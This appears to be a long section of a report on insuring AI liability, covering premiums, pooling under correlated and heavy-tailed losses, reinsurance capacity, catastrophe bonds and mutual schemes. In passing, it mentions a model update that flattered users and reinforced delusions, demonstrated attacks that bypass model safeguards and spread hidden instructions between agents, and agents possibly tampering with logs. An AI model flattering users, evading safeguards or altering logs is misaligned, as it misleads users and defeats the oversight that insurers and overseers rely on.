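Under Dietz and Walker's rule, many insurers would probably choose full backing. If the layer were an insurer's only business and its ruin limit were 0.5%, it would have to hold the full $1 billion whenever it gave the 2% estimate a weight above 0.21. At a lower weight, it would hold nothing, because the weighted chance of a claim would be below 0.5%. With an expected claim of $10.5 million, the midpoint of the range, the premium would jump from $10.5 million to $90.5 million as the weight crossed 0.21.

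Real insurers have other business, so their capital would usually fall somewhere in between. An insurer with 20% backing is in effect using the same $1 billion to support five such layers. That is reasonable if the accidents they cover are very unlikely to happen in the same year, but this assumption is hard to defend if all five layers cover AI developers.

How much uncertainty adds to the premium depends on which agreed probability it is compared with. If everybody agreed that the chance was 1.05%, the insurer with no other business would still need full capital backing and charge $90.5 million, so uncertainty would add nothing. If everybody agreed that the chance was 0.1%, the rule would let the insurer hold no capital, and the premium would be $1 million. A safe developer that can't prove it is safe could therefore pay $89.5 million more than one that can. The true gap is smaller, because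 few insurers would promise to pay $1 billion while holding no capital.

### What a developer would pay

To a company that buys insurance by choice, cover is worth roughly the chance of the accident times what the accident would cost it without insurance. That cost may exceed $1 billion, because a developer with a large unpaid judgment could lose customers or have to raise money on bad terms.

If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, a premium of $81 million is worth paying only if the uninsured accident would cost the developer more than $81 billion. A company worth $50 billion can't lose that much. At a 2% chance, a premium of $100 million is worth paying if the accident would cost the developer more than $5 billion. Safe developers would therefore tend to decline the cover, and risky ones would be more willing to buy it. An insurer that understood this would assume its customers were the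 risky developers and charge accordingly. With 20% backing, the break-even costs fall to $17 billion and $1.8 billion, so some safe developers might buy.

A small developer has even less reason to buy, because most of the layer exceeds what it could pay anyway. If it is worth $200 million, cover against a 2% annual chance of losing everything is worth about $4 million a year to its owners.

Weil argues that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. That is right for a single $1 billion layer, where a $90 million premium is less than 2% of the FRONTIER Act's proposed $5 billion revenue threshold. But fully backing the $20 billion policy discussed earlier at 8% would cost $1.6 billion a year, about a third of that threshold.

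These premiums wouldn't be in proportion to the risks, either. Weil's view is that a developer priced out of the market is probably doing something not worth its social cost, but this holds only if the premium is close to the expected harm. At a 0.1% chance of an accident, the fully backed premium is 81 times the expected harm within the layer, which could stop a useful and fairly safe project. If the same accident would also cause $1 trillion of harm above the layer, as in the earlier example of compulsory cover, the premium would be far too low. The insurer would have no commercial reason to correct either error.

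The United States has already tried compulsory cover for an ambiguous risk. In the late 1980s, the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay up to $1 million for leaks. Kunreuther and colleagues report that few insurers would cover the tanks, because without inspections nobody could estimate the chance of a leak. States set up funds, financed by fuel taxes and fees from owners. By one estimate, the funds charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would have. The funds let owners comply with the law, but such low fees gave them little reason to replace old tanks.

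### Whether the surcharge taxes opacity

Weil sees a benefit in the uncertainty loading. Developers would pay more when their systems were hard to evaluate, so the loading would act as a "tax on opacity and misalignment". They could lower their premiums most quickly by letting insurers see more of their systems.

For the $1 billion layer, that tax is roughly $9.5 million a year. If an insurer can't tell where a developer's annual chance of a full loss falls between 0.1% and 2%, it expects to pay $10.5 million a year. If the developer opens its records and convinces the insurer that the chance is 0.1%, the expected claim falls to $1 million. The developer saves the difference, which is about 10% of a fully backed premium. Most of the premium is a charge for the size of the layer, which is the same for careful and careless developers.

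The extra premium is larger if underwriters behave as they did in the surveys. The storage-tank underwriters added 54% for ambiguity to a price that left out profit. The same increase on a $10.5 million expected claim is $5.7 million, which would bring the total saving from openness to about $15 million. The actuaries' ninefold increase for losses that happen together would raise the $10.5 million to about $95 million, and a developer could save most of that $95 million by removing the ambiguity. But the ninefold increase comes from about twenty people pricing an imaginary warranty. Some of them may have been allowing for the cost of capital, in which case adding a separate $80 million for capital would count it twice.

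Sharing safety records with an insurer also has drawbacks for the developer, since it could reveal trade secrets or help a plaintiff later. Even a developer that shares everything may not be able to prove that its risk is low, because a few years of records provide almost no evidence about an accident with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance. Sharing may even raise the price if the records contain bad news. This is partly how the extra premium for uncertainty should work, since insurers could reasonably assume that developers who refuse to share their records have something to hide.

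Kunreuther and colleagues' interviews with reinsurers help Weil's case. The reinsurers tended to refuse cover at any price if they thought they hadn't been told something important, or if they couldn't judge how good their information was. When experts merely disagreed about the probability, or the risk was unfamiliar, the reinsurers would probably still sell cover and might charge more. A developer that shares its near misses, test results and records of its agents' behaviour can't settle the experts' disagreement about catastrophes, but it can remove the insurer's reason to suspect that it is hiding something. If the law required cover, that could decide whether the developer got a quote at all, which matters much more than a 10% discount.

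## Whether pooling AI policies spreads the risk

An insurer that backs a $1 billion layer with $200 million of capital relies on pooling, which means spreading risk across many policies that seldom produce large claims in the same year. Pooling fails when one cause produces claims on many policies, and can also fail when losses have extremely heavy tails. AI liability could have both problems.

### Why pooling works for ordinary claims

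Take the earlier example of policies that each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim, and assume that the claims are independent. An insurer with one such policy would need nearly the full $10 million to survive a 1-in-200 year. If premiums cover expected claims, an insurer with many policies needs far less for each:

| Policies sold | Expected claims | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Capital needed per policy |
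|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $40 million | $300,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $190 million | $90,000 |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | about $1.27 billion | about $27,000 |

Expected claims grow in proportion to the number of policies, but the standard deviation of total claims grows only with the square root of that number. A larger insurer can therefore charge less per policy without taking more risk. At an 8% cost of capital, the capital behind each policy costs $24,000 a year in the smallest pool and about $2,200 in the largest, compared with an expected claim of $100,000.

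### What a shared failure leaves behind

Now suppose that a tenth of each policy's variance (the square of its standard deviation) comes from a failure that all the policies share. Pooling averages out the other nine tenths and leaves the shared tenth untouched. If one policy's loss has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss across n policies has a standard deviation of

σ · √(0.1 + 0.9/n).

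| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent policies | The same with a 10% shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of σ | 100% of σ |
| 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32% |

If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below √0.1, or about 32%, of a single policy's, however many policies the insurer sells. Ten uncorrelated policies would reduce it to the same level.

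Even the 10% figure doesn't determine how much capital the insurer needs. If the 1,000 policies face a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that produces claims on 32% of them, the 1-in-200 loss is about $3.2 billion. If the shared failure instead has a 0.4% chance and hits about half the policies, the 1-in-200 loss is only about $180 million, although the shared part of the variance is still 10% and each policy still has a 1% chance of a claim. That is less than with independent claims, because the shared failure, which would cost the insurer about $5 billion, is now too rare to affect the 1-in-200 loss.

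Nobody has enough AI claims to measure how much of the risk is shared across policies. Insurers can only list the causes that AI policies have in common and judge how serious each one is.

### What AI policies have in common

Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. The figure comes from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Elsewhere they describe it as the three companies' share of sales of model access to businesses, which can differ from their share of deployments because one customer may run many cheap agents and another a few expensive ones. On either measure, a fault at one provider could affect many of an insurer's policies.

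A provider can introduce such a fault through a deliberate change without realising it. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. An insurer covering hundreds of products built on a model like that would have been exposed to the same fault in all of them. Providers also retire old models, which can force many customers to switch at about the same time to a replacement with no track record.

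Some weaknesses affect every provider's models. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that get past the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. Many agents also connect to outside tools through the same standard, the Model Context Protocol, so a security flaw in it could expose all of them. So far these attacks have been demonstrations that caused no major loss. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do damage than asbestos had.

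A court ruling can also change the risk of thousands of policies at once. If an appeal court decides that a business is liable for whatever its chatbot tells customers, expected claims rise on every policy that covers a chatbot. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected changes in legal doctrine for the near-collapse of the American liability insurance market in the 1980s. According to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026), early rulings are making the businesses that use AI liable rather than the developers. That is worse for pooling, because a fault in one model then produces claims on many customers' policies instead of one claim on the developer's. The same article describes AI exposure building up across general liability, professional liability and directors' cover, so selling several kinds of policy may not solve the problem.

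A new model can raise claims even if it has no flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If attackers got a model like that, every cyber policy would become riskier at once.

The last cause is the hardest to model. Agents from different companies increasingly deal with each other, and their mistakes could amplify one another, as the reactions of trading algorithms do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues think at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

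### Whether customers can spread the risk themselves

An insurer could try to split its policies evenly among three providers. If the providers' faults were independent, the part of the standard deviation that remains however many policies the insurer sells would fall from 32% to 18%. But this would not reduce the risk from a court ruling or from a weakness that all models share.

Customers also often use more than one provider. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey of chief information officers (CIOs) at large companies, in which 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. In EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, which seems to draw on the same survey, 81% of CIOs were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68%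 a year earlier. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, found that by June 2026 most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform.

Using more than one AI provider helps with outages, because a customer with a working backup can switch. It helps less with wrong answers, which may have harmed somebody before anyone thinks of switching. A firm that uses OpenAI for customer service and Anthropic for programming is also exposed to faults at both companies. Each fault affects less of the firm's work but could reach more of the insurer's policies.

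### Losses so heavy-tailed that pooling adds risk

Pooling can also fail when losses are independent. When the tail index is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and combining losses makes a bad result more likely.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) builds on a theorem that Chen and others had proved shortly before. The theorem shows that the average of several independent infinite-mean Pareto losses is more likely than a single such loss to exceed any given amount.

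The case of a tail index of exactly 1 is simple enough to work out. Measure losses in multiples of the smallest possible loss, so that the chance of one loss exceeding t is 1/t. For the average of two losses to exceed t, their total must exceed 2t. Adding up all the ways this can happen gives

P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > t) = 1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²).

Suppose two AI policies have independent losses, each of which exceeds t with probability 1/t for any t of at least 1. If two insurers share the policies equally, each bears the average of the two losses, which exceeds t with probability 1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²). The second term is positive for every t above 1, so sharing raises the chance of exceeding any such threshold. The chance of exceeding 10 rises from 10% to 11.5%, and the chance of exceeding 100 rises from 1.00% to about 1.03%.

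This is because one loss above 200 is enough to push the average of two above 100. A loss that large is half as likely as a loss above 100, but there are two chances of getting one, so the effects cancel. The extra 0.03 percentage points come from pairs of losses that are each below 200 but add up to more than 200.

With n policies, a single loss above nt is enough to push the average loss above t, and any of the n policies could produce one. If the tail index is α, the chance that the average exceeds a very large t is therefore about n^(1−α) times the chance that a single policy's loss does.

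| Tail index | Effect of pooling 100 independent policies on the chance of a very large average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times less likely |
| 1.5 | 10 times less likely |
| 1 | About the same |
| 0.65 | 5 times more likely |

Chen and colleagues also model a market in which several firms each start with one such loss and can trade shares of them. No firm splits its loss with the others, and at most they swap whole losses. Firms can still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have none and are more willing to bear risk.

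Tail indices this low appear in real data. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, though. In a study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, six of eight business lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two of those estimates were significantly below 1. Nobody has an estimate for AI liability. Cyber losses are probably the nearest comparison, and they suggest that an insurer shouldn't assume the index is above 1.

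Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend these models while accepting that no loss can really be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. They argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that results from a capped model can depend heavily on where the modeller puts the cap. If the tail index is 0.65, for example, raising the cap from 1,000 to 1 million times the smallest loss raises the average loss from about 30 to about 360 times the smallest.

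### Policy limits and the nondiversification trap

A policy limit is a better answer to the objection than a modeller's cap because it is written into the contract. If an insurer can never pay more than $50 million on a policy, its average claim is finite, and a large enough pool of independent policies will reduce its risk.

A small pool may still increase it. Take losses with a tail index of 1, limit each policy to 1,000 times the smallest loss, and give the insurer capital of 100 per policy. The insurer fails if the average loss exceeds 100:

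| Policies in the pool | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.03% |
| 10 | about 1.1% |
| 20 | below 0.1% |

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For policies with equal limits and a tail index of 1 or less, pooling is harmful when the number of policies is at most the limit divided by the capital per policy, which is ten here. With more than ten policies, a single full-limit claim is not enough to ruin the pool, and the risk of ruin falls quickly.

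*Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) describes the consequence. Suppose 20 insurers each hold one of these policies. If all 20 pooled, each would cut its chance of failure from 1% to below 0.1%. But two insurers that pooled on their own would become slightly more likely to fail, so neither has a reason to go first. The market can therefore remain without pooling even though it has enough capital for pooling to make everyone better off. The paper suggests that a central agency could coordinate the insurers.

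Insurers can probably sell enough of today's AI policies for pooling to reduce their risk. An insurer that sells $50 million limits and holds $5 million behind each policy needs more than ten policies. Pooling may not reduce risk for compulsory cover of frontier developers. If an insurer held $1 billion behind each $20 billion policy, pooling would start to help only above 20 policies, and there may be only five or so developers to insure. Combining their policies would then add risk even if their accidents were independent. A pool like the nuclear insurers' could still help by putting more capital behind each policy, which is a separate benefit from spreading the risk.

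The two failures can also happen together. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study losses that are the product of a shared factor and a part specific to each customer. Losses from a faulty AI model fit this form, with the severity of the fault as the shared factor and the customer's reliance on the model as the specific part. They prove that if the shared factor has a heavy enough tail, such as a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less, pooling never lowers the Value at Risk at any level, however the customer-specific parts are distributed.

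Suppose each customer's loss is the severity of the fault times that customer's reliance. The chance that the severity exceeds r is 1/r, and each customer's reliance is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance that one customer's loss exceeds 100 is the average of 1% and 3%, which is 2%. In a pool of a million customers the average reliance is 2, so the chance that the average loss exceeds 100 is also 2%. If the severity had a tail index of 1.5, so that its average was finite, pooling a million customers would cut the chance only from 0.31% to 0.28%.

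### Hurricanes, cloud outages and model failures

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which produce thousands of claims at once, partly by also selling policies in places that one storm can't reach. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane, unlike a model failure, also comes from outside the insured businesses and has a measurable strength, so an insurer can link wind speed to damage. No equivalent scale exists for a faulty model update, which might be harmless in a chatbot that sells shoes and ruinous in one that approves loans.

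This difference can also work in the insurer's favour. A hurricane damages most of the buildings in its path, whereas a model fault may lead to claims from only the few customers who used the model in a particular way, though nobody knows how many that would be.

Cloud outages are a closer match for AI failures. Trout and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, and cyber insurers have modelled the failure of such a provider for years. But model providers do not yet have the long record of short interruptions that the big cloud companies have. An outage is also obvious, and the direct loss stops growing when the service returns, whereas a faulty agent may seem to work normally while giving plausible wrong answers, so claims could build up for months before anyone connects them.

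### AI accumulation scenarios

Nobody appears to have published a model of AI accumulation that estimates insurers' losses, and the Lloyd's Market Association's scenarios do not amount to one. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms, universities and regulators to estimate the largest probable loss, the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss and how claims would spread between policies. A British House of Commons committee has also called for this kind of work.

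*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives its largest estimate for losses across the whole economy, where an AI disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. This estimate is based on older cyberattack scenarios, and insurers would pay only part of the $100 billion. The nearest insurance equivalent is the 2017 Lloyd's and Cyence estimate for a hack of a cloud provider.

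An insurer can roughly estimate the loss from a single fault across its own policies without any probabilities. Suppose its 1,000 customers with $10 million limits use the same models as the CIOs in a16z's survey, and a fault leads to full-limit claims from 1 in 20 of the customers it affects.

| What fails | Customers exposed | Claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 780 | 39 | $390 million |
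| Anthropic's models | 440 | 22 | $220 million |
| A tool that all agents share | 1,000 | 50 | $500 million |

All three cost more than the $190 million the insurer would pay in a 1-in-200 year if its claims were independent. A fault in OpenAI's models would exceed that amount if it led to claims from only 2.5% of customers. The 1-in-20 rate is invented, but the exercise shows that the true rate is the number an insurer most needs to find out.

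### How insurers limit their exposure to a provider's failure

For now, insurers mostly rely on low limits and on excluding failures that begin with the model provider. None of the products Leung and colleagues examined covers the combined losses of many policyholders from one provider's failure. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one company but can't easily price a provider's mistake that affects many companies.

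Munich Re's aiSure, which backs the performance guarantees that AI suppliers give their customers, manages the problem less drastically by limiting what it will pay on each guarantee, charging by volume and requiring regular reports. Leung and colleagues note that the reports could let it spot a cluster of failures early. They expect other insurers to set a lower payout limit for provider failures next. In the OpenAI row of the table, a $1 million limit for such failures would cut the insurer's cost from $390 million to $39 million.

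Insurers also use aggregation clauses, which decide when several claims on a policy count as one event. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million for each event after a $500,000 deductible, and a faulty update leads to forty claims of $1 million. If they are one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they are forty events, it pays $500,000 on each, or $20 million. But if each claim were $400,000, the insurer would pay $10 million for one event and nothing for forty, because each claim would fall below the deductible. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts usually decide by time and place, which helps little when a model makes the same mistake in many places over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance whether, for example, similar errors from one bad set of training data count as a single loss.

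The simplest control may be to cap the total policy limits that depend on any one AI provider, just as property insurers cap their exposure on a stretch of coast. An insurer would first have to know which models its customers use. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, cloud companies or data sources.

If an insurer excludes provider failures altogether, the remaining claims are closer to independent, and pooling works much better. Customers then bear the losses from provider failures themselves, all at about the same time, and under terms like OpenAI's, most could recover no more than a year's fees from the provider.

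## How much loss reinsurers, investors, mutual insurers and governments can absorb

Insurers could stop excluding provider failures and sell developers much larger limits if someone else agreed to bear part of the loss. Reinsurers are the obvious candidates, and in 2026 they have more capital than ever.

### Reinsurance capital in 2026

The broker Aon put the world's reinsurance capital at about $800 billion as of June 30, 2026, according to Global Reinsurance. Most of it belongs to reinsurance companies. The remaining $144.5 billion is alternative capital, which hedge funds and other investors put directly behind insurance risks (Jimenez-Sanchez 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*).

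Other brokers estimate less reinsurance capital. Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) counts only capital dedicated to reinsurance and projects $705 billion for 2026. For 2025, Aon estimated $785 billion, Marsh Re $663 billion and Gallagher Re $648 billion. The Gallagher Re figure comes from Bolivar's *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion* (2026).

Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, make up nearly half of the alternative capital. Artemis (2026), a news service that tracks them, counted $65.6 billion outstanding at the end of June and $67.6 billion by late November.

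Reinsurers commit far less to cyber risk, the closest existing comparison to AI. Araullo reports in *Cyber's great contradiction* that Gallagher Re expects yearly demand for excess-of-loss cyber cover, which pays the part of a loss above a set amount, to nearly double to $9 billion by 2030. That implies roughly $5 billion now, not counting reinsurers' agreements to pay a fixed share of many insurers' cyber claims. Artemis reports that the rating agency AM Best counted only $1.2 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025.

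| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All reinsurance capital (Aon) | About $800 billion | June 2026 |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding (Artemis) | $67.6 billion | November 2026 |
| Excess-of-loss cyber limits (implied by Gallagher Re's forecast) | Roughly $5 billion | 2026 |
| Cyber catastrophe bonds (AM Best) | $1.2 billion | End of 2025 |

### Why one risk can use only part of the money

The $800 billion in capital already backs promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and lawsuits around the world. A reinsurer that lost most of its capital on AI couldn't keep those promises, so reinsurers limit how much they can lose on any one event.

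Capacity to absorb losses is lower for risks that are hard to spread geographically. Unlike a hurricane, one piece of malware can hit insured firms in Florida and Japan on the same day. Gallagher Re makes this argument about cyber risk in Artemis' *Property-cyber blended solution for costly tail risk needs ILS participation*, and expects the bond market to cover more of the risk as a result. The argument applies at least as well to AI.

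Reinsurance companies hold about $655 billion of the $800 billion. The table shows how much of that they could lose on one AI event, depending on how many take part and how much of its capital each will risk.

| Share of reinsurers' capital taking part | Each risks 2% | Each risks 5% | Each risks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| A third | $4.4 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion |
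| All of it | $13 billion | $33 billion | $66 billion |

The upper rows are more realistic for now. In mid-2026 Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) described American reinsurance capacity for individual risks as "Abundant for property and constrained for casualty". An AI developer needs casualty cover, which means liability and similar insurance. Prices for individual property risks had fallen by 20% to 40%, while casualty prices were flat or up by as much as 15%.

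An AI disaster could also shrink reinsurers' capital just when they needed it. Reinsurers invest in shares and bonds, and Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared. In early 2026, the war with Iran caused a mild market shock, pushing down bond and share prices, and Aon found that the total investment return at some reinsurers fell to almost zero.

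Gallagher Re suggests selling cyber and property cover together with one shared limit. In its example, the combined policy would cost $15 million, compared with $20 million for separate policies. It costs less because a hurricane and a malware attack rarely happen in the same year, but if both do, the insurer has only one limit to pay for them. An insurer could buy AI cover this way and pay less, though the arrangement adds no new money. Aon, by contrast, sees a growing need for separate covers for cyber events that hit many policyholders at once.

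### Whether private markets can bear tens of billions

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that private markets could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and could barely insure anything larger. Natural disasters support the first half of the claim. Marsh Re estimates that reinsurers paid about $27 billion for catastrophes in 2017, more than in any year since. Reinsurance capital still rose that year, from $595 billion to $605 billion by Aon's count.

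Insured catastrophe losses came to $109 billion in 2025. Reinsurers bore about 12% of them, and the insurers that had sold the policies bore most of the rest. The private market therefore already pays more than $100 billion in a bad year.

But it collects premiums for these disasters every year from hundreds of millions of households and businesses. Insurers would face an AI loss of $27 billion having collected almost no premiums for AI. Cyber insurers have had decades to build up premiums and have never faced a loss close to that size. The largest so far, NotPetya, cost them more than $3 billion, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. Araullo reports that Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re have modelled a single malware event that would cost insurers about $16 billion, as much as a whole year's cyber premiums.

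The claim is most believable for losses spread across thousands of policies. NotPetya's losses were spread this way, so nobody had to agree in advance to insure one customer for $3 billion. A developer that wants $20 billion of cover needs dozens of companies to agree in advance to insure it. The largest cover any AI developer is reported to have arranged is OpenAI's $300 million.

Private capacity runs out somewhere above the tens of billions of dollars. A $100 billion loss would use up an eighth of the world's reinsurance capital, and reinsurers would have to cover next year's hurricanes with what was left. A $1 trillion loss would exceed all of it. Slow lawsuits would help a little, because insurers might pay a $50 billion liability over ten years and raise new money in the meantime. They would still have to set aside the full expected cost as soon as they recognised it, so an insurer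 could fail its solvency test long before it had paid all the claims.

### How a catastrophe bond pays

Investors in a catastrophe bond take on disaster risk without owning an insurance company. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection for two years. It sets up a separate legal entity, a special purpose vehicle, which sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe investments. The insurer pays the investors a yearly coupon on top of the interest those investments earn. If the disaster defined in the bond happens, the vehicle gives the insurer some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back after two years.

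Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the full payout in advance, so the sponsor doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay. This arrangement, called full collateral, makes the bond expensive, because the money can't back several promises at once as a reinsurer's capital can. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

The contract has to define what releases the money, which investors call the trigger.

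| Type of trigger | When the bond pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses pass a set amount | Slow, and depends on the sponsor's claims records |
| Index | Losses across an industry pass a set amount | The sponsor's losses may not follow the industry's |
| Parametric | A measurement, such as wind speed, passes a set level | The measured event and the loss may not coincide |

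The early cyber deals that the Geneva Association (2024) lists for 2023, including a two-year bond from Chubb that covers up to $150 million, used indemnity triggers. Indemnity triggers suit insurers that pay claims within months. An AI liability case may take five years to reach a judgment, and investors would have to leave their money in the vehicle until then.

An AI bond with a parametric trigger would pay sooner but would require a measurable event, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. The Hugging Face break-in would have met that condition, although nobody had reported any damage from it by late August. The trigger could also miss a real disaster if agents tampered with the logs.

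### The proposal for AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor these bonds without an insurer, to cover a defined set of large AI disasters. It suggests combining two types of trigger. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm that the developer was liable before anyone received it.

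The developer's coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices that works like a credit rating. A developer with better safety practices would pay less.

The article estimates the yield with a simple formula:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a multiple of 4 to 6 on that expected loss, since they usually get 2 to 5 and charge more for unfamiliar risks. It puts the coupon at 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

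The starting size is believable. The average catastrophe bond in the first half of 2026 raised $285 million, according to Aon, and Gallagher Re thinks investors would buy up to $500 million of a single cyber bond. But $500 million shared among five developers is a third of what Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case. Even $5 billion would cover a small part of a loss in the tens of billions.

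### Whether investors can judge the risk

Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about how dangerous AI is, although some people hope they would because investors would be betting their own money. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, and somebody would still have to carry out an expensive assessment before a bond could be sold.

The price would also be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could mean that investors see a 2% yearly chance of losing everything and want a large reward for their uncertainty, or that they see an 8% chance and want a smaller reward. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would itself be a warning that the risk is higher than developers assume, but investors might just as well refuse to buy because they had no idea how large the risk was.

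A safety index could solve this problem only if developers disclosed a lot of information, and investors would not trust it until it had a track record. Credit ratings can be checked against a century of defaults, but an index of catastrophic risk could go decades without a catastrophe to test its scores against.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster would probably drag down the shares of AI companies in the same week that AI bonds lost money, which gives investors another reason to hold back. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Hedge funds could do that easily, but needing to do it makes the bonds less attractive to a pension fund that wants a simple investment unconnected to the rest of its portfolio.

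Cyber bonds have had mixed success. Gallagher Re says investors no longer demand the extra yield they required on the first deals, and the largest bond so far raised $300 million for the insurer Beazley. But Artemis reports that the rating agency S&P counted only three public cyber bonds in 2025, all from sponsors that had issued them before, and expected Axis and Swiss Re not to renew theirs. Investors can evidently learn to price a new man-made risk, but after three years cyber bonds made up only about 2% of the catastrophe bond market.

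### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Developers have much less of the investors' information problem, if they have it at all. That helps the case for the mutual that Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for AIUC, proposed in Lawfare in September 2026. They argue that experts seldom investigate what went wrong, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers. A mutual would have a financial reason to investigate.

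Trout and colleagues model their AI insurance proposal on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by American nuclear power companies that also works with ordinary insurers and reinsurers. They credit NEIL with helping the industry regulate itself, because each member's money depends on how well the others run their plants. Unlike the AI proposal, NEIL mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants and for the electricity they have to buy when a plant is out of action. A separate scheme covers harm to the public, which is the kind of harm that matters most for AI.

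A mutual could greatly reduce the capital needed to insure even five developers. Suppose each wants $10 billion of cover and has a 1% chance a year of an accident that uses all of it. On its own, each would need the full $10 billion to keep its chance of falling short below 1 in 200, or $50 billion between them. If their accidents are independent, the chance of two or more in one year is only about 1 in 1,000, so a mutual with $10 billion could cover all five to the same standard.

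The saving disappears if the developers share a weakness. If 0.6 percentage points of each developer's 1% risk come from a flaw that would cause accidents at all five in the same year, the mutual needs the whole $50 billion again. OpenAI has said that the major labs do share a weakness, so it would be risky to assume that their accidents are independent.

The mutual also has to raise its first $10 billion. If its five members each paid $200 million a year, this would take ten years, and there is about a 40% chance of an accident before then. The members could instead promise to pay up to $2 billion each after an accident. But the developer that caused it might be bankrupt, which would leave $8 billion, and the other four might also be short of money if customers and investors had lost confidence in AI. Power companies are much better able to pay after an accident elsewhere, because people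 still need electricity.

Mutuals in other industries usually have many more members than a mutual for AI companies would. Shipowners' mutuals, for example, cover most of the world's merchant fleet. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that many large American law firms set up mutuals despite competing fiercely. The post suggests making AI companies jointly liable for damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a reason to form a mutual without being ordered to. The idea is attractive, but law firms may be a poor comparison because one lawyer's mistake doesn't usually lead other lawyers' clients to sue.

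### Price-Anderson and nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers the public against American nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe three layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

Reactor owners pay for the industry layer after an accident, each owing an equal share per reactor, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors, a $5 billion accident would cost insurers $500 million and the owners about $47 million per reactor. Each reactor's share is capped at around $137 million. Owners may pay in yearly instalments, so victims could wait years for some of the money.

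The Act caps operators' liability at the first two layers. For the government layer above them, it commits Congress only to review the damage and decide what to do. Victims of a $100 billion accident would have a firm claim to about $13.5 billion and would depend on a vote in Congress for the rest.

The Act did get private insurers to take part. In 1957 they offered $60 million per reactor, which was a lot for the time, and the government promised another $500 million. The industry's layer later replaced the government's promise. Trout and colleagues say the arrangement gave insurers the confidence to bear more risk and power companies the cover they needed to build plants. But after almost seventy years of experience, insurers offer less in real terms than they did in 1957, when $60 million was worth roughly $700 million in today's money.

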